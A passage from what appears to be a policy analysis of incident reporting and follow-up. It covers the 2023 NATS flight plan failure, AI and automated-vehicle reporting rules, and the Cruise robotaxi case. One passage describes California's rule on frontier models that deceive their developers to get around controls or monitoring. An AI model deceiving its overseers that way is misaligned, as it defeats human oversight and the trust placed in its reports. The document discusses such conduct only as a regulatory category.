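Accident investigators can recommend changes but cannot order them. The US transport department has 90 days to answer a recommendation from the NTSB, and recipients of recommendations from EU investigators have the same deadline. A regulator may refuse a recommendation but must do so publicly, and the NTSB publishes whether it considers the response acceptable.

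### The UK failure through all three routes

After the flight plan failure of 28 August 2023, NATS wrote an operating instruction for recovering quickly from the same fault and trained its technical operators to use it. Engineers also added filters to catch any flight plan that matched the pattern that had caused the failure. They could do this without the manufacturer because the message switch already had a filtering function.

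The filters protected the processor until a repair by its manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, went live on 19 September, 22 days after the failure. The processor had failed once in almost five years, and at that rate the chance of a repeat within 22 days was about 1%. But the filters took little effort to add, and an airline could have filed a similar route the next day.

The manufacturer's change only stops the software from choosing the wrong waypoint when two have the same name. In July 2024 the CAA said it would also work with NATS to ensure that the processor keeps running through errors nobody specified in advance.

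The independent panel's review took much longer but covered far more. The CAA published the panel's 34 recommendations in November 2024, more than 14 months after the failure. Eleven were for NATS alone, nine for the CAA, five for airports and airlines, and five for the government. The other four were shared.

The panel was also more critical of NATS than NATS's own investigation had been. That investigation found that the manufacturer had left required logic out of the code, but recommended only that NATS keep applying its existing design method. The panel wanted a review of how NATS assures its software. NATS had also rated its lack of an up-to-date map of its systems as a minor finding, and the panel thought it should be a major one. These differences are a good reason to have an outside review, even if it is slow.

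Some of the problems were already known from a report on a NATS outage in December 2014, which described a significant lack of joint planning for major incidents. The first industry-wide rehearsal under the new recommendations took place in February 2025. NATS's investigators found little readily available evidence that the company had consistently followed up on earlier lessons.

### What "complete" meant by 2026

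The CAA's *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL’s August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025) lists 18 of the 34 recommendations as complete at the end of April 2025. NATS believed it had finished its share, but the CAA was still checking the evidence, using the same standard it applies when closing a safety finding after an audit.

That check made some difference. In December, the CAA's second progress report (2025) listed 32 recommendations as closed or built into continuing work, but the CAA kept two open and asked NATS for more evidence on them. One concerned keeping as much airspace capacity as possible during a disruption, and the other a forum for senior leaders from NATS and its customers. The CAA closed both in its June *Addendum* (2026), so all 34 now count as "complete" or "embedded".

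"Embedded" can mean that the action is only planned. The CAA put at least 12 recommendations in this category, including new consumer powers and stronger financial incentives for NATS. The consumer powers need legislation, which the government will introduce "when parliamentary time allows", according to the Department for Transport's *Publication of CAA report on progress with recommendations* (2025). The incentives depend on a price review that the CAA expects to finish in 2028. NATS expected a penalty of about £1.8 million for 2023, a small fraction of what the failure cost airlines.

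An item marked "complete" may also have led to little change. The panel suggested that NATS set a target for how it should compare with air traffic services abroad. After consulting its customers, NATS reported that they considered the existing measures sufficient, and the CAA closed the item. On software diversity, the CAA recorded that NATS had produced a policy and a review but did not describe their contents, so the progress reports do not show whether the flight plan processor and its backup still run the same software.

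On 8 September 2026, within three months of the last closure, controllers at NATS's London centre lost some live flight data and had to hand over aircraft manually. NATS (2026) reported handling 6,094 flights that day instead of the roughly 8,000 it had forecast. It traced the fault to a previously unknown defect in old software and said the fault was unrelated to the 2023 failure. The supplier had delivered a repair within eight days, and NATS was testing it while temporary measures were in place.

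The regulator, the CAA, has commissioned another independent review, which will also consider a disruption on 21 September and should report by 8 March 2027, according to CAPA's *UK NATS publishes report on Prestwick centre technical issue in Sep-2026*.

The September failure tested the earlier recommendations about capacity and early warning. It does not prove that the recommendations were useless, since no review could have listed every hidden defect. NATS held its first call with airlines and airports at 13:40, which was 55 minutes after it stopped all UK departures, if the time in Infosecurity Magazine's *NATS Air Traffic Control Failure Cost UK Economy £33m* is right. In 2023 the first call came about 45 minutes after the first restrictions took effect. This gives little sign that the calls now start sooner, though the comparison is crude because airlines also hear about restrictions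 from Eurocontrol. The CAA also saw progress in how NATS handled another incident in July 2025.

### What the rules for AI require

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance since 2021. Under the June 2025 version of its order, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or send someone to hospital. They report less serious crashes of vehicles with automated driving monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. The order covers only crashes, so it does not apply when a stalled robotaxi delays an ambulance.

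California has long required companies that test automated vehicles to report disengagements, which occur when the technology fails or the test driver has to take over for safety. Those reports don't cover commercial service. In 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles published draft rules that would add reports on immobilised vehicles, which could include cars stuck waiting for help.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to:

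- a death or serious harm to health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Providers generally have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, but ten days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems. The main rules for those systems now start in December 2027 at the earliest, so the reporting duty probably has little practical effect before then.

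Other parts of the AI Act come closer to covering cases where human oversight is infeasible. If an organisation has reason to believe that using a high-risk system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities, even if no harm has occurred. This duty could apply to a plant whose operators can no longer follow what their AI system is doing, but only if its managers recognise the loss of oversight as a risk. Air traffic control is largely outside these rules because the Act leaves most of aviation to the EU's civil aviation law.

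Newer rules require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. In the EU, they must report to the Commission's AI Office. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives them 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

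California requires developers to report several types of critical safety incident, most of which involve actual harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Developers must report this if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The rule therefore covers oversight lost through deception, but not oversight lost simply because a model is too fast to follow.

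| Rule | What triggers a report | Can a report be due without harm? |
|---|---|---|
| EU and UK aviation rules | Listed occurrences, including sector overload | Yes |
| NHTSA crash order | A crash | No |
| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident | Only for some breaches of rights |
| AI Act, duties of users | Reason to believe that use may present a risk | Yes |
| California's frontier AI law | A critical safety incident | Yes, for deception that defeats controls |

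None of these rules requires a report simply because nobody could have overseen the system. Regulators could add such a requirement without asking for a report on every lapse. For instance, they could require operators to report whenever a safety-critical AI system runs for more than five minutes while its overseers cannot monitor it or intervene. Five minutes would be far too long for a car and perhaps too short for a chemical plant, so each sector would need its own threshold.

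### Cruise and other broken routes

Reporting rules also depend on companies reporting incidents fully. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car dragged her about 20 feet while attempting to pull over. This fallback manoeuvre, meant to move the car out of traffic to a safer place, added to her injuries.

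Cruise staff knew about the dragging when they met regulators the next day. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had planned to play the full video and rely on it to show the dragging. Internet problems interrupted the video in some meetings, and nobody pointed out the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the manoeuvre from another agency and received the full video only on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the department the full video on 3 October. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software. It later paid $1.5 million to NHTSA, $112,500 to the state's passenger service regulator, and $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. General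 Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The car had recorded what happened, but regulators relied on Cruise to explain it. They would have depended less on the company if it had been required to hand over the video and driving logs within a day. Regulators would also need staff who can read such logs, but the UK panel found only two engineering inspectors dedicated to overseeing all of NATS's systems.

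A finding can also fail to reach the vendor. US hospitals must tell a medical device's manufacturer about deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused, but they need not report a malfunction that harmed nobody. Suppose radiologists lose confidence in a tool that flags bleeding and start clicking past its alerts. The vendor may see only that the hospital still uses the tool every day. A contract could require hospitals to share how often staff ignore or override alerts, which might reveal the problem before a patient is harmed.

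Vendors can also leave operators uninformed. For example, the rewritten flight plan software no longer had a check that NATS had never known about. NATS argued that inspecting a supplier's code was not its job. The panel thought that was reasonable, but wanted NATS to review how it makes sure suppliers test their software enough.

Sometimes a finding reaches the regulator but goes no further. In 2022 Waymo argued that parts of its permit application were trade secrets, including details of how it handles emergencies, and won a court order that prevented California's Department of Motor Vehicles from releasing them. Firefighters, who have to deal with stalled robotaxis, had an obvious interest in the same information.

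### How much to publish

The best reason for confidentiality is that people report more when they feel safe. An air traffic controller who admits to losing track of the traffic gives the service a chance to fix problems with the job, but may not report again if the admission appears in a newspaper. Removing the controller's name does not always protect them, because colleagues at a small tower will know who was on duty.

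Publishing findings can also create a security risk. A precise description of the flight plan that stopped two processors could have helped someone stop them again. Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, and raw incident counts can mislead the public, as with Tesla's and Ford's crash reports.

Operators can learn from a failure elsewhere only if they hear about it. More than 3,000 waypoints around the world share a name with another, so other air traffic services had good reason to check their own software after the UK failure. Publication also lets outsiders check whether a company or regulator has fixed what it says it has. Outsiders could see that some of the "embedded" recommendations were still plans only because the CAA published its progress reports.

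The arguments for secrecy mostly concern who made a report and how to exploit a fault. Operators can withhold both and still publish the conditions under which oversight becomes infeasible. For example, "Controllers could not check this tool's routes with more than 15 aircraft in the sector" does not identify a controller or reveal any code. The vendor may lose sales if this is published, but that is a weak reason to let another control room discover the same limit while directing aircraft.

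Security concerns usually justify delaying publication, but not permanent secrecy. NATS publicly described the duplicate waypoint problem a week after the 2023 failure, when filters were in place to catch a repeat but the permanent repair was not. If no temporary protection exists, an operator could privately warn others who use the same system, then publish once they have had time to act.
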